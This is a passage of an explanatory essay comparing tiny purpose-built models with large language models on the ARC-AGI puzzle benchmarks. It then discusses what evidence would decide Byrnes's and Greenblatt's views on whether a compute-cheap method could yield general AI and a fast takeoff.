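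Training the Tiny Recursive Model took about three days on four H100s. At 30% of peak speed, that is roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost under $600. One person at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal wrote the paper. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is even smaller, with 76,000 weights, and is not trained before it sees a puzzle. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces a puzzle's examples and uses that description to fill in the missing grid. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card.

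| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | 45% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 16% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 67% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 98% | 77% |

In 2025 a model with about a hundred-thousandth as many weights as DeepSeek-R1 beat it on puzzles designed to test reasoning. The scores come from slightly different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. The result is good evidence that a clever design can replace a great deal of computing power on a narrow task.

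The comparison favours the small model, however. It trained almost entirely on such puzzles, with 1,000 rotated, shifted or recoloured versions of each, whereas the language models were general systems. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public version of the model that solved 40% of the puzzles. Its official score depends on a vote among its answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. With one attempt and no vote, it solved 29%.

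Their more damaging finding is that the model depends on the label it receives with each puzzle's grids. When the researchers replaced the labels with blank or random ones, it solved none of the puzzles. They suggest that the model uses each label to retrieve a solution method it learned for that puzzle. It therefore can't solve a new puzzle straight away, as a person can. The repeated thinking also added little, since the first pass already gave 94% of the final accuracy.

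So far, the design has also gained little from more compute. On a set of very hard Sudokus, doubling the number of layers cut the score from 87% to 80%, and adding a mixture of experts made the model much worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that large networks memorise such small data sets, but says she has no theory to support this. The model gives one fixed answer to each question, so it can't write text or code. Researchers were still working on the design in November 2026, when *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) appeared.

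### How the large models caught up

The large models soon passed the small ones. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which limited computing power, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents a puzzle. Poetiq, a small start-up, wrote software that made Gemini 3 Pro propose answers, check them against the examples and try again. According to Chollet and colleagues, this raised the model's score on the same test from 31% to 54%, and the cost from 81 cents to $31 a puzzle. A few months later Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also reached 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at 52 cents a puzzle, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

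Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that accuracy on these puzzles had become mainly an engineering problem, while efficiency still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". They argued that the models' reasoning depends more on prior knowledge of a subject than people's does. Chollet's company is looking for those new ideas, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the contest results available then supported it.

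ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests efficiency more directly. Players must discover the rules and goals of small games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but the best large model at launch scored 0.5%. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. So a test that seemed to need a new idea was nearly solved in about six months. OpenAI may have found new ideas, but it applied them to a very large model.

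### Evidence that would decide the question

A small system would support Byrnes's view if it learned many unrelated skills from scratch, with no more than about 10²² FLOP of training and without copying answers from a larger model. ARC-AGI-3 would be a reasonable first test. A network trained on a few chips would show the kind of learning he means if it learned an unfamiliar game in about as many moves as a person, without having practised on similar games. It would be stronger evidence if the same network then learned to read or write programs. Outsiders would have to repeat the result, which would cost very little. A working model of the cortex would also support his view if it beat ordinary deep learning on any useful task, which existing models do not.

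If a language model passed his company test, his claim about its limits would be wrong. A method that needs less computing power might still exist, but general AI would no longer depend on it. A new method that first worked well on tens of thousands of chips, or that companies added to their existing models, would support Greenblatt's view.

Byrnes predicts that the new method will look like a minor academic field until a year or two before superintelligence, and perhaps until the week it arrives. Both he and people who think he is wrong would therefore expect the present lack of impressive small systems, which makes it weak evidence for either side. His range of 5 to 25 years runs to 2050, so it could take decades for the passage of time alone to prove him wrong.

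If the method appeared, others could copy it even faster than they copied o1, because they would not have to wait for data centres. Any lead would depend on keeping the method secret, as in Yudkowsky's original scenario. Byrnes thinks a careful group could slow the takeoff only if it kept the method to itself and was far ahead of everyone else, and even then would gain months at best.
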